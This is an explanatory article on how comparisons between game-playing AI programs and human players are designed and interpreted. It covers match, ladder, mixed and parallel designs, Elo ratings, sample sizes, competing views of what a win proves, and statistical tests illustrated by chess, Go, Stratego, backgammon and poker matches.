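# Testing AI models against human players: how the comparisons are designed and what they show

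## What it means to test a model against human players

Researchers have tested game-playing programs against people for almost as long as such programs have existed. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, then the strongest program, 3½–1½. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, whose successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers have since announced wins over leading players at Go, poker, Stratego and several video games.

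Games suit this kind of test because their rules are fixed, their results are rarely disputed, and the popular ones already have many ranked human players. A win is often reported as proof that the machine has passed human ability or is *superhuman*, which should mean better than the best human players. Whether the win supports that claim depends a good deal on how the organisers set up the test. The machine is now usually a *model*, a program whose play comes more from training than from hand-written rules, but the logic of the test is the same for both kinds of program.

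### Four designs

A *head-to-head match* is a fixed series of games between one model and one person or team. In May 1997, Deep Blue played six games against Kasparov, winning two, losing one and drawing three. The organisers can choose the strongest living opponent and agree on the time limits beforehand. Strictly speaking, the result shows only whether the program beats that opponent under those conditions.

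A *ladder* is a public online ranking in which a matchmaker pairs players and ratings change after each game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered a program on the ladder of Generals.io, a war game in which players see only the squares they own and those next to them. Over two months, the program won 946 of 1,147 rated games and stood first in all ten weekly standings, which they note are one continuous record rather than ten separate tests. A ladder is the right design for finding out where a program would rank among the people who play there. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) describes an earlier program that played 4,700 games against people on the same site and settled among the top 25.

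In a *mixed game*, models and people play in the same game of three or more players, as rivals or teammates. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, was tested in two such formats. In one, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). In the other, a single copy played 10,000 hands against five people at a time from a pool of 13 professionals, and it won about $480 per hundred hands, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*. A mixed game shows how a player does in a particular group. One person among five copies of a program is in a different position from one copy among five people, and each player's winnings depend partly on how the others play against each other.

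In the last design, *parallel play*, people and models separately face the same task or opponents, and researchers compare their scores. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used records of 411 people playing long runs of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, each with an exploitable pattern. They then gave four language models the same opponents and nearly the same instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than the people did, mainly because they spotted the patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B did worse than the people, and its performance declined as the games went on. Researchers have also used this design for guessing games in which people and language models predict the next word of a text.

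Parallel play can show who does better at the shared task, but not who would win face to face. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, nobody can gain a lasting edge over a player who chooses at random, because random choices give an opponent nothing to exploit. Against the 15 patterned programs, though, the same player would win only about a third of the rounds and finish well behind both the people and the better models.

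The design also depends on people and models doing the same task. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) compares language models with published human results on puzzles in which players must get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. Three models solved every puzzle, while people solved 98.5% and took on average at least one more unnecessary step than the models. But people saw every link on a page, whereas the benchmark limits how many links a model sees, and the players' skill varied widely. The paper therefore treats the human results as a rough reference.

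### Programs for one game and general-purpose language models

"AI beats humans at poker" and "AI beats humans at rock-paper-scissors" are usually claims about different things. The Generals.io program is a network with about 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It takes a description of the board and outputs a probability for each possible move. It began with random play and improved by playing against itself for seven days on four graphics processors. It can play only the two-player version of Generals.io.

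A general-purpose language model, such as Gemini or GPT, learns instead to predict text one *token* (a word or word fragment) at a time. It can play a game it wasn't built for when someone describes the rules and the position in words and software extracts a move from its reply.

A specialised program's win is evidence about that program at that game, and its developers may have spent years on nothing else. A language model's win needs further evidence before it can support the much broader conclusions people are tempted to draw about the model's general reasoning. The fact that a chess program can beat any grandmaster is also no evidence of how well a chatbot plays chess.

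### Win rate and Elo rating

The simplest summary of a result is the *win rate*, the share of games won, with a draw counting as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × draws) / games

If a draw counts as half a win, Deep Blue's two wins and three draws in six games give a score of 3.5/6, or 0.58, although it won only a third of the games. Poker is an exception because it is scored by money won per hand.

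A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the opponents were. On Generals.io, the program won 88.4% of its games against people with site ratings below 80 and 69.6% against those rated 100 or more. Its overall win rate would have been higher if it had played fewer strong players.

*Elo ratings* deal with this problem. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the score between the players:

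expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. For a player rated 100 points lower, D is −100, so the exponent is 0.25. Ten to the power 0.25 is about 1.78, so the player's expected score is 1/2.78, or 0.36, and the opponent's is 0.64. Over a hundred games, 0.36 could mean 36 wins and 64 losses, or 16 wins, 40 draws and 44 losses, because the formula gives only the total score. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player rated 400 points lower has an expected score of 0.09.

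After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). Whoever runs the ratings chooses the constant K. If K is 20, the player in the example gains 12.8 points for a win and 2.8 for a draw, and loses 7.2 for a defeat. A larger K makes a rating follow recent form more closely, but also makes it fluctuate more from game to game.

The choice of K can strongly affect how certain a ranking appears. Straka and colleagues recalculated Elo ratings from all 173,776 ranked games on the Generals.io ladder during the two months of their study, using three values of K. Their program came first each time, by between 137 and 156 points. However, they estimated a 0.3% chance that some other player rated at least as high with K at 10, and a 25% chance with K at 40, where a rating reflects only about the last ten games. The ratings agree reasonably well with the program's direct results.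 A lead of 154 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.71, and the program won 189 of 256 games, or 0.74, against Mithraaaa, whom the site's community regards as its best player ever.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding a thousand points to every rating on a list would not change any prediction. Ratings from separate lists are therefore not comparable unless enough games connect the lists. In November 2026, Stockfish led a rating list for chess programs at about 3650. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. From these two ratings, the formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.01 against Stockfish, or roughly one draw in forty games. That may well be close to the truth, but it is not a measurement, because Stockfish's rating comes mostly from games against other programs and Carlsen's comes from games against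 people.

The same caution applies to ratings for language models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon a rating of 515 on one of its lists, with a 95% *confidence interval* (the range of true ratings compatible with the results, given stated assumptions) from 481 to 552. This rating can be usefully compared with GPT-5.5's 458 on the same list, but not with chess ratings, where 515 would indicate a very weak player.

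### Samples of games and samples of people

A test against people samples both games and people, so a result based on many games may still rest on very few people. *RuleSmith (2026)* reports a test in which three of its authors each played 40 games of a strategy game against small language models, 20 against a model with 2 billion parameters and 20 against one with 8 billion. They won 80% of the 60 games against the larger model, with a 95% interval from 68% to 88%. That interval treats the 60 games as independent, but the same three people played all of them and may have been learning as they went. The 80% figure is a reasonable description of how those three fare against that model, but three volunteers who also wrote the study are weak evidence about people in general, and the paper itself cautions against generalizing from them.

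A little algebra shows why more games do not cure this. Suppose a model plays n games against each of m people, chosen at random, and the researchers use its overall win rate to estimate how it does against people at large. The variance of that estimate, a measure of how far it tends to stray from the truth, is

B/m + W/(m × n)

where B stands for how much the model's true win rate differs from one person to the next, and W for the luck within individual games. Raising n shrinks only the second term. If the model wins 30% of its games against half the population and 70% against the other half, B is 0.04 and W is 0.21. Two hundred games against one person then leave a typical error of about 20 percentage points, nearly all of it from the accident of who that person was. One game against each of two hundred people brings the error down to about 3.5 points.

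Ladders only partly avoid this problem. The Generals.io ladder had 14,616 players during the two months, and the program played 1,069 rated games against people. About 290 of those games, more than a quarter, were against the two highest-rated players on the site. Those games help show whether the program can beat the strongest players, but they make its overall win rate of 82% a poorer guide to how it would do against an ordinary visitor.

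The number of people a test needs depends on the claim. A few opponents, or even one, may be enough to show that a program is better than the best human players, provided those opponents really are the best and play enough games. A claim about typical people requires testing many of them, and even then it does not extend to experts. Wang and colleagues, who studied 411 rock-paper-scissors players, say that their results describe average behaviour and that expert players would probably have read their opponents better.

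### Where machines stand in December 2026

Specialised programs now play better than the best people in chess, Go, the main forms of Texas hold'em poker and Stratego. In chess, the last known human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 could match the human champion even if the champion had a thousand times as much thinking time, and their 2026 announcement of Stockfish 19 reports a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. People can still win with a large enough head start. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon, playing with an extra knight, beat the program Komodo 5–1. In Go, AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017, and a later version that learned only from self-play won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke. In poker, *Poker AI* (Pinheiro,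 2026) credits Cepheus with essentially solving the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, DeepStack and Libratus with superhuman play in the two-player game without a betting limit, and Pluribus with extending those advances to more players. Programs overtook the best people later in Stratego, a board game in which both sides hide the identities of their pieces, when Ataraxos, the program introduced in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026), beat the game's most decorated player.

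## Three views of what a win over people proves

Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, and finished with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. People disagree about what a score like this proves. Most builders of game programs hold what might be called the *champion view*, that beating the best player in an agreed match proves the program is better than people at the game. On the *terms view*, the score shows only who won under the conditions of that match. On the *range view*, what matters is where the program falls among all the people who might play it, which a match against one opponent can't show.

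### The champion view

People who favour games as tests usually start with the faults of other tests. A language model may have seen the answers to a written test during training, and once every model scores close to 100%, the test no longer separates them. Asking people to judge the models' answers avoids both problems but makes the result depend partly on taste. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced Game Arena, a platform where language models play one another, argued that games give "a clear, unambiguous signal of success" and become harder tests as the opponents improve. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* made much the same case in 2026, when the company added games of social deduction and calculated risk.

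Expert judges also stop being useful once a program passes them. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that for decades, grandmasters' grades of a chess program's moves would have matched its strength fairly well. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters would play were no longer always the winning ones. A match doesn't need such a judge, because the rules determine the winner even when nobody watching understands the moves.

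In a well-run match, the human player also has good reason to try. Sokota and colleagues paid Niemeijer $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, and his results against Ataraxos earned him another $300. They spread the games over three weeks to let him rest and prepare, and told him that the program would not adapt to his play. He could therefore look for a weakness and keep exploiting it, which Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered a large handicap for the program. Margins between top Stratego players are normally very small, so a win rate of 85% against the best of them is hard to attribute to a bad day.

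What a win proves depends largely on who the opponent was. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, won 84% of its games on the online platform Gravon, almost exactly Ataraxos's figure, and ranked among the top three players there. But *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) claims only that DeepNash reached the level of human experts. DeepNash played strong players on one website, while Ataraxos played Niemeijer, who has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first in the world.

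On the champion view, a program that beats the best player can also beat everybody else. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, inferred "superhuman performance" from their program's 2–0 win over OG, the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game for teams of five. They did not think the match showed that the program, OpenAI Five, could cope with everything people might try, so they opened it to the public for four days. In that time, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against it and won 42. People abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, some perhaps for technical reasons. Even with all of those left out, the program won 99.0% of the remaining games.

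Other builders have claimed superhuman play without testing their programs against people. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) called the program AlphaZero superhuman at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go after 100-game matches against other programs. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish at chess, won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and won 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero. The argument is that those programs were already better than people, so a program that beats them must be better still. In Go the argument has an extra step, since AlphaGo Zero had beaten the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

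### The transitivity assumption

All of this assumes that strength is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, where "beats" means wins more than half the time. Strength is not transitive in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors, who beats one who always chooses paper, who beats the player who always chooses rock. Researchers have studied in some detail whether real games behave like this.

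Elo ratings assume that advantages add up along a chain of players, which is a stronger assumption than transitivity. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A wins 55% of games against B, B wins 52% against C, and A wins 90% against C. By the Elo formula, the first two figures put A about 35 points above B and B about 14 above C. A should then win about 57% of games against C, far below the 90% in the example. The players' order is still transitive, and the champion view needs only the order. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) measured how cyclic several real games are, including chess and StarCraft II, and concluded that real-world games are transitive but not additive.

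Cycles do occur among strong programs. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) examined results between Zen, an older commercial Go program, and cut-down versions of AlphaGo. A version using only AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version using only its policy network, which proposes moves. The policy-network version beat Zen, and Zen beat the value-network version. A list of Elo ratings cannot show this cycle because it ranks the three programs in a single order. The full AlphaGo beat all three, so the cycle did not include the strongest player.

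Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that this pattern is general. They picture a game's possible strategies as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many cycles exist among players of that skill. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to nearly everyone, widest somewhere in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

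Part of their case is a proof that long cycles must exist. In a long game, two players can use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following while the result is still open. They can then play out the result that a prearranged table assigns to that pair of strategies, and the table can contain any cycle. In Go, the players can exchange at least 1,000 bits of information this way, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible person plays like that, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, so the proof is weak evidence about actual opponents. Their measurements on nine real games are more relevant, and these show the spinning-top shape.

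Those measurements used strategies generated by programs. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in more than a billion records of human chess games from two websites. Cycles were most common at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players are found, and became rarer as ratings rose.

This mostly supports the champion view. If a program belongs at the top of the spinning top, it should beat everyone lower down. But beating a particular champion may not show that it belongs there, because the program might have won through a style that happens to trouble that champion. Czarnecki and colleagues think that cycles may affect programs more than people, since training can settle on a strategy that beats the opponents it was trained against but is still easy to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022)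 reports that a Go expert on the research team defeated programs that top professionals normally cannot beat. Those professionals would presumably beat the expert, which would complete a cycle.

A ladder rating also relies on the assumption that results are transitive. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when results do not fit the Elo model's assumption, long-run ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets. Suppose A wins 70% of games against B, B wins 70% against C, and C wins 70% against A. If everyone plays everyone equally often, all three win half their games and have equal ratings. If nine in ten of A's games are against B and the rest are against C, A wins 66% overall and will be rated above B, though nobody's play has changed. This is a reason to combine a ladder with direct matches. Straka and colleagues did this when they called their Generals.io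 program superhuman, citing both its ladder rank and its wins over the two strongest human players.

### The terms view

People who hold the terms view worry less about who won than about what others conclude from the win. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) collected reactions to programs' successes at backgammon, chess, Go, StarCraft and Dota 2. Deep Blue's designers made no speculative claims in their paper, but a magazine article headed "Be Afraid" moved from the match to imagining machines with consciousness and free will. Another article, about AlphaGo Zero, described AI as becoming "smart and self-aware". Canaan and colleagues chose their examples and did not sample the press systematically, so the examples show that exaggeration happens but not how common it is.

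They trace part of the problem to the habit of inferring competence from performance, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks has described. A person who could beat the best Go players could certainly also play on a smaller board or lose on purpose, and could probably manage a passable game of chess. Most game programs can do none of these things without further training. The inference that works for people therefore fails for programs, and a score alone doesn't show this.

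The other part of Canaan and colleagues' argument is about fairness. In sport, a contest is usually considered unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Which circumstances should count depends on the game; strength, for example, should matter in weightlifting but not in chess. They list seven ways a program and a person may be unequal, from what each can see to how much each has practised, and argue that nobody could remove all of these differences.

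Suppose the organisers of a chess match tried to make it completely fair. They could give the human player the program's advantages, such as its opening tables and spare boards for trying out moves. Carried far enough, this would leave the person passing on moves chosen by the same program, which would then be playing itself. They could instead take the advantages away from the program, but everything a program does is calculation of some kind, so a strict ban on mere calculation would rule out any achievement by any machine. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on completely fair terms, and that success at a single game can never establish human-level intelligence.

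The argument about intelligence is convincing, but complete fairness is too strict a test of whether a result is valid, because two people never play on completely equal terms either. Canaan and colleagues observe that spectators admire a human player for knowing more, calculating further or staying calmer, and may object to the same advantages in a machine. In most of their technical papers, the builders claim superiority at a named game, which is a much smaller claim than human-level intelligence. Ataraxos could therefore be better than anyone at Stratego even if Canaan and colleagues are right about intelligence.

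Researchers who report a win must still state the terms of the match and claim no more than those terms support. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a version of Dota 2 with 17 of the game's 117 heroes (the characters that players control) and without certain items. The win is good evidence about the restricted version, but the match could not show whether the result extends to the full game. Canaan and colleagues do not dismiss results of this kind, and they note that a landmark win often leads to further research that removes some of the machine's special advantages.

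Calling a system "superhuman" can leave the terms of the comparison unclear. The word might mean better than the average person, the average expert, or anyone who has ever played. It also usually leaves out cost. Canaan and colleagues point out that a "superhuman" system is of little use as a replacement for people if running it costs several times as much as hiring them. These distinctions matter little in chess, where the best programs are so far ahead that they are superhuman by every reasonable definition under normal rules.

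In other games, whether a program counts as superhuman can depend on the definition. The forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* divides progress into four stages: programs worse than the best people, programs that beat people in normal play, programs that people can still beat with tactics designed against them, and programs that win even against such tactics. Its author asks whether the third stage should count as superhuman. A reply suggests instead reporting the highest-ranked person whom the program beats more than 40% of the time and the lowest-ranked person who beats the program more than 60% of the time.

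The suggestion is a useful test of whether results against the program follow the rankings. If Elo ratings described the game perfectly and there were no draws, both people would be rated about 70 points above the program and so would rank close together. If the second person ranks far below the first, the results do not follow the rankings, and the size of the gap gives some idea of how much they differ. This need not mean there is a cycle, since the program may lose to both people more often than it wins. But it does mean that a good result against a top player may not carry over to everyone ranked lower.

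### The range view

Reporting results against two ranked people instead of giving one verdict is already a step towards the range view, which places the program within the spread of human ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed procedure for doing this, though for cognitive tests rather than games. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match the full range of human thinking. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which also built AlphaGo and AlphaZero, so more than one of these views can exist within the same laboratory.

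One proposal divides thinking into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and would test each with several tasks. In this form of parallel play, a large sample of people would do the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The model's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing models with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want the sample to cover a wide range of human ability, but they also want to predict how a model will do in real situations, which call on abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and sharpen through schooling. They think a model that falls below the sample's median on even one of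 the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real tasks. A model at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. They also mention the stricter requirement of matching the best person in the sample, and note that it is difficult to put error bars on a maximum.

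In games, such a sample would show how a program compares with ordinary adults but reveal very little about how it compares with experts. If one adult in 100,000 plays a game at master level, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including a master. A program could outscore all 1,000 and still lose to every master. In a game that most adults have never learned, such as Stratego, reaching the 99th percentile may take little more than a season at a local club. A percentile therefore means little unless one knows whether the sample consisted of adults in general, regular players or professionals.

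How much this matters depends on how wide the human range is. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, has estimated how many years programs took to cross it. Its *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts the first draughts program in 1951, beginner's level at around 1956 and superhuman level in 1994, a crossing of about 38 years. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for Go, ending in 2017. For StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) estimates about twenty years from beginner to high professional level. During most of those decades, programs could beat some people but not others, so readers could learn very little from a report of a win that didn't describe the loser.

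AI can cross the range of human performance much faster outside games. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs that sort photographs into categories went from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years. The time taken is only a rough measure of how wide the human range is, because it also depends on how fast the field was moving and how many people were working on the problem.

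The history of draughts shows how unreliable individual dates can be. In 1962 a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM beat Robert Nealey, whom the company's newsletter described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the nation's foremost players. According to the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, whom AI Impacts quotes, Nealey's tournament results never justified the description, and he first won the state title four years after the game. The later date is doubtful too. The program Chinook became champion in 1994 when Marion Tinsley, the greatest draughts player of all time, withdrew because of pancreatic cancer after six games, all drawn. The draws suggest that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, but do not show that it was superhuman. AI Impacts took most of its data from Wikipedia, found several discrepancies there and calls the rest somewhat unreliable.

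There is also less evidence about the middle of the range than one might expect. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to answer AI Impacts' question for several other tasks but largely gave up, partly because researchers had tested some of the programs only against experts. The champion view is partly responsible for this gap, because someone who believes that beating the best players settles the matter has no reason to recruit average ones.

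### Where the views agree and where they part

Supporters of all three views could agree that chess programs play better than people under normal rules, and that beating a weak player proves little. But they would want different proof of a new claim. On the champion view, a clear win over the best living player in a match both sides agreed to would be enough. Someone who holds the terms view would want the claim to name the rules, the equipment and the opponents, and would be more impressed if the program kept winning when these changed. Someone who holds the range view would want a percentile with a margin of error, and an account of how the researchers chose the human players.

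The number of games matters differently under each view. For the match with Niemeijer, Sokota and colleagues needed enough games to show that luck hadn't decided it. They chose 20, and in Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant in which chance matters more, they ran series of 50 against top-ranked players. On the range view, those games would be more informative if spread over many people. Extra games don't answer the terms view's objection, because a program with an unfair advantage would have it in every game.

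The disagreement over which people to test against is about whether strength is transitive, which can be tested directly by having lower-ranked players play the AI. After the match with Niemeijer, people attending the 2025 Stratego World Championship played 40 games against Ataraxos and won only 2, as one would expect if strength at Stratego is transitive. The result is not conclusive, because people who attend a world championship are not typical players and 40 games gave them little chance to look for weaknesses.

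People disagree about equal terms partly because they want to explain different things. If both sides accepted the conditions beforehand, someone who holds the champion view sees little to object to. But their agreement does not show what caused the result. A player might willingly face a program that reacts faster than any human could, and the program's win would still be poor evidence of better strategy. To settle this, researchers can change one condition at a time and see whether the program still wins.

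Human adaptation is a problem for both the champion view and the range view. A win rate from first encounters may fall once people have studied the program and shared what they learned, so a percentile measured this year could be wrong next year even if the program stays the same. Niemeijer's three weeks of preparation were a serious attempt to deal with this, though one person might miss a weakness that a larger community would find. Worsening results for the program as people gain experience of it would be evidence of adaptation.

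The widest disagreement is over what a game measures. Google describes games as a robust signal of a model's general problem-solving intelligence. Canaan and colleagues deny that any one game can show human-level intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues want several differently structured tasks for every faculty, because the quirks of one task can raise or lower a score. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, a Google DeepMind account, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) credit games with some of the laboratory's biggest breakthroughs but concede that "the real world doesn't come with scores and rule books". Google also notes in its announcement that Stockfish would beat every leading language model at chess. This weakens Google's claim, because Stockfish can do nothing except play chess, so skill at chess is not by itself a sign of general problem-solving. The inference from chess skill to general ability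 must therefore depend on how the player acquired that skill, and it is more plausible for a model that picked up chess while learning to predict text than for a program built to play it.

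## How many games it takes to tell skill from luck

The better player doesn't always win a game. In poker and backgammon, the result depends partly on the cards or dice. Even in chess and Go, where the rules leave nothing to chance, players have bad days and choose openings that happen to suit their opponents. A match score is therefore only an estimate of how the two sides would do if they kept playing, and it is less reliable when the match is short.

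### The binomial test

The simplest check on a score starts by supposing that the two sides are equally strong, so that each game is a coin toss. One then works out how often the coin would do at least as well as the program did. This probability is the *p-value*. For k wins in n games without draws it is

p = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n games the program wins. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

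AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol was not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold. Five games can go 32 ways, and six of them include at least four wins for AlphaGo, so an evenly matched program would do at least as well 6/32 of the time (p = 0.19). Only a 5–0 score, with a p of 0.03, would have met the threshold. A program that won 80% of its games against Lee on average would win all five only about one time in three, so the match was likely to fall short of significance even if AlphaGo was far stronger.

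This test is *one-sided* because it counts only results that favour the program. A two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided results in Lee's favour, doubles the figure to 0.38. Neither figure is the probability that AlphaGo won by luck, which also depends on other evidence. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 five months earlier, and a later version beat Ke Jie.

Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov is weaker evidence still. Draws are usually set aside, which leaves the program with two wins in three games. If each player were equally likely to win a game, the program would do at least that well half the time. Even three wins and three draws would have given a p-value of 0.125. Kasparov also resigned the second game in a position that later analysis suggests he could have drawn. With a draw there and the other results unchanged, the match would have ended 3–3.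 He had won the 1996 match 4–2, so he led 6½–5½ over the two matches, although IBM had strengthened the machine in between.

### How many games are enough

If there are no draws, a player rated 100 Elo points below an opponent still wins a five-game match about one time in four, an eleven-game match about one time in six, and a 101-game match about one time in 500.

Anyone planning a match can turn this around and ask how many games it would take to show a given advantage. There are two risks to limit. One is declaring a program better when it is only equal, and the other is missing an advantage that really exists. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of the first and a 20% chance of the second, which statisticians describe as a 5% test with 80% *power*. If q is the program's true win rate, the number of games needed is roughly

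n = [(0.82 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

The bottom of the fraction is the program's advantage. Because the whole fraction is squared, halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of games.

| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Games needed, about |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 620 |
| 60% | 70 | 150 |
| 65% | 108 | 67 |
| 70% | 147 | 37 |
| 75% | 191 | 23 |

In the last row, the program would have to win at least 16 of the 23 games. The count excludes draws, so if half of all games are drawn, the match must be twice as long.

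Few people will play 620 games against a program, so matches with human champions can usually confirm only large advantages. Online matches can be longer. The Generals.io program won 189 of 256 games against the site's best player, a result that is almost certainly not due to luck. A match that is too short can also hide a real advantage, so a p-value above 0.05 does not show that the two sides are equal. A program with a true win rate of 60% will usually fail to reach significance in 20 games.

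### The backgammon program that beat a better player

On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, the program BKG 9.8 played Luigi Villa, who had just become world backgammon champion, in a match to seven points for a winner-take-all purse of $5,000. A backgammon game normally counts for one point, but a player can offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must either accept or concede the game at the current stake. BKG 9.8 won 7–1, taking four of the five games and gaining its other three points through doubling. Its 4–1 record in games was the same as AlphaGo's, with the same p of 0.19.

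Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote the program, reported in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980) that his analysis of the games confirmed Villa was "certainly the better player". Villa made no serious errors. The program made at least eight plays that ranged from doubtful to obviously bad. It also wrongly accepted a double in the third game, but a lucky turn at the end of that game saved it. Berliner then gave the program the 80 positions in which Villa had had a real choice, and it chose Villa's move in 51 of them. In the other 29, Berliner thought the program's move was clearly better once and clearly worse seven times, and he left the remaining 21 for stronger players to judge.

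The program also got better rolls than Villa, as Berliner acknowledged in the paper and in an interview, *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*. A human assistant rolled the dice for the program, and Villa rolled his own.

The program's victory over Villa should not have been very surprising. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would win a seven-point match against a world-class player about a third of the time. The former world champion Paul Magriel had put the program's chances at 35 to 40%, though Berliner recalled in the magazine article *Backgammon AI* that he had thought this too enthusiastic. Bookmakers in Monte Carlo offered 3 to 2 on the program and 1 to 2 on Villa, which implies a chance of about 37% for the program after removing their margin. A player equal to Villa would have won half the time. The victory was therefore only one and a half times as likely from Villa's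 equal as from a good intermediate player, so it is weak evidence that the program was the stronger of the two. Berliner wrote that a longer series would have been much more useful.

Berliner learned more from studying the moves than from the score, but this method depends on the judge's view of what counts as a mistake. *Overall rating*, a page in the manual for the backgammon analysis program GNU Backgammon, describes this problem. One of the program's measures compares the two players' errors, which favours players who choose moves as the program does. If a version that looks no moves ahead analyses its own game against a version that looks two ahead, it will rate itself the favourite, although it is the weaker player. Another measure subtracts an estimate of each player's luck from the actual result. According to the manual, this should be unbiased. Poker researchers have developed the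 same idea much further.

### Duplicate deals and the Claudico match

In no-limit Texas hold'em, players may bet any amount up to all their chips, so a few large pots can outweigh thousands of small ones. Players measure results in *big blinds*, the larger of two compulsory bets that start each hand. Professionals consider a lead of 5 big blinds per 100 hands sizable, but luck has a far larger effect on any single hand. In *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), a program played a million hands against itself, and the result of a hand had a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the average) of about 13 big blinds. After the million hands, one copy was ahead by 1.9 big blinds per 100, though its true advantage was zero. With that much luck, it takes about 260,000 hands before the 95% confidence interval for a lead of 5 big blinds per 100 excludes zero.

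*Duplicate deals* are the oldest way to reduce the effect of luck. Two people play as a team against the program, and each hand is played twice, with the cards reversed the second time. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives an example. One person holds a pair of aces against the program's kings and wins $5,000. In another room, the person's partner holds the kings against the program's aces and loses $10,000. The first result alone suggests that the human outplayed the program, but the two together suggest that the program made better use of the same cards, by $5,000.

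Claudico, a program that Ganzfried helped build at Carnegie Mellon, played under this system in Pittsburgh in 2015. Its opponents were Doug Polk, Jason Les, Dong Kim and Bjorn Li, four of the best specialists in the two-player game. Each played 20,000 hands over about two weeks, for a total of 80,000. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Their lead was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level.

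Experts described the same result differently. Ganzfried called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans". Burch and colleagues wrote that it was on the edge of significance and hard to draw a conclusion from, even though professionals considered the margin huge. If a 95% interval is centred on 9 and only just includes zero, it must extend to about 18 or 20 at the other end. The match was therefore equally compatible with the humans having no advantage and with their having one twice as large as they showed. Such a result is sometimes called a "statistical tie", which is misleading because a real tie would have an interval that covers only small differences.

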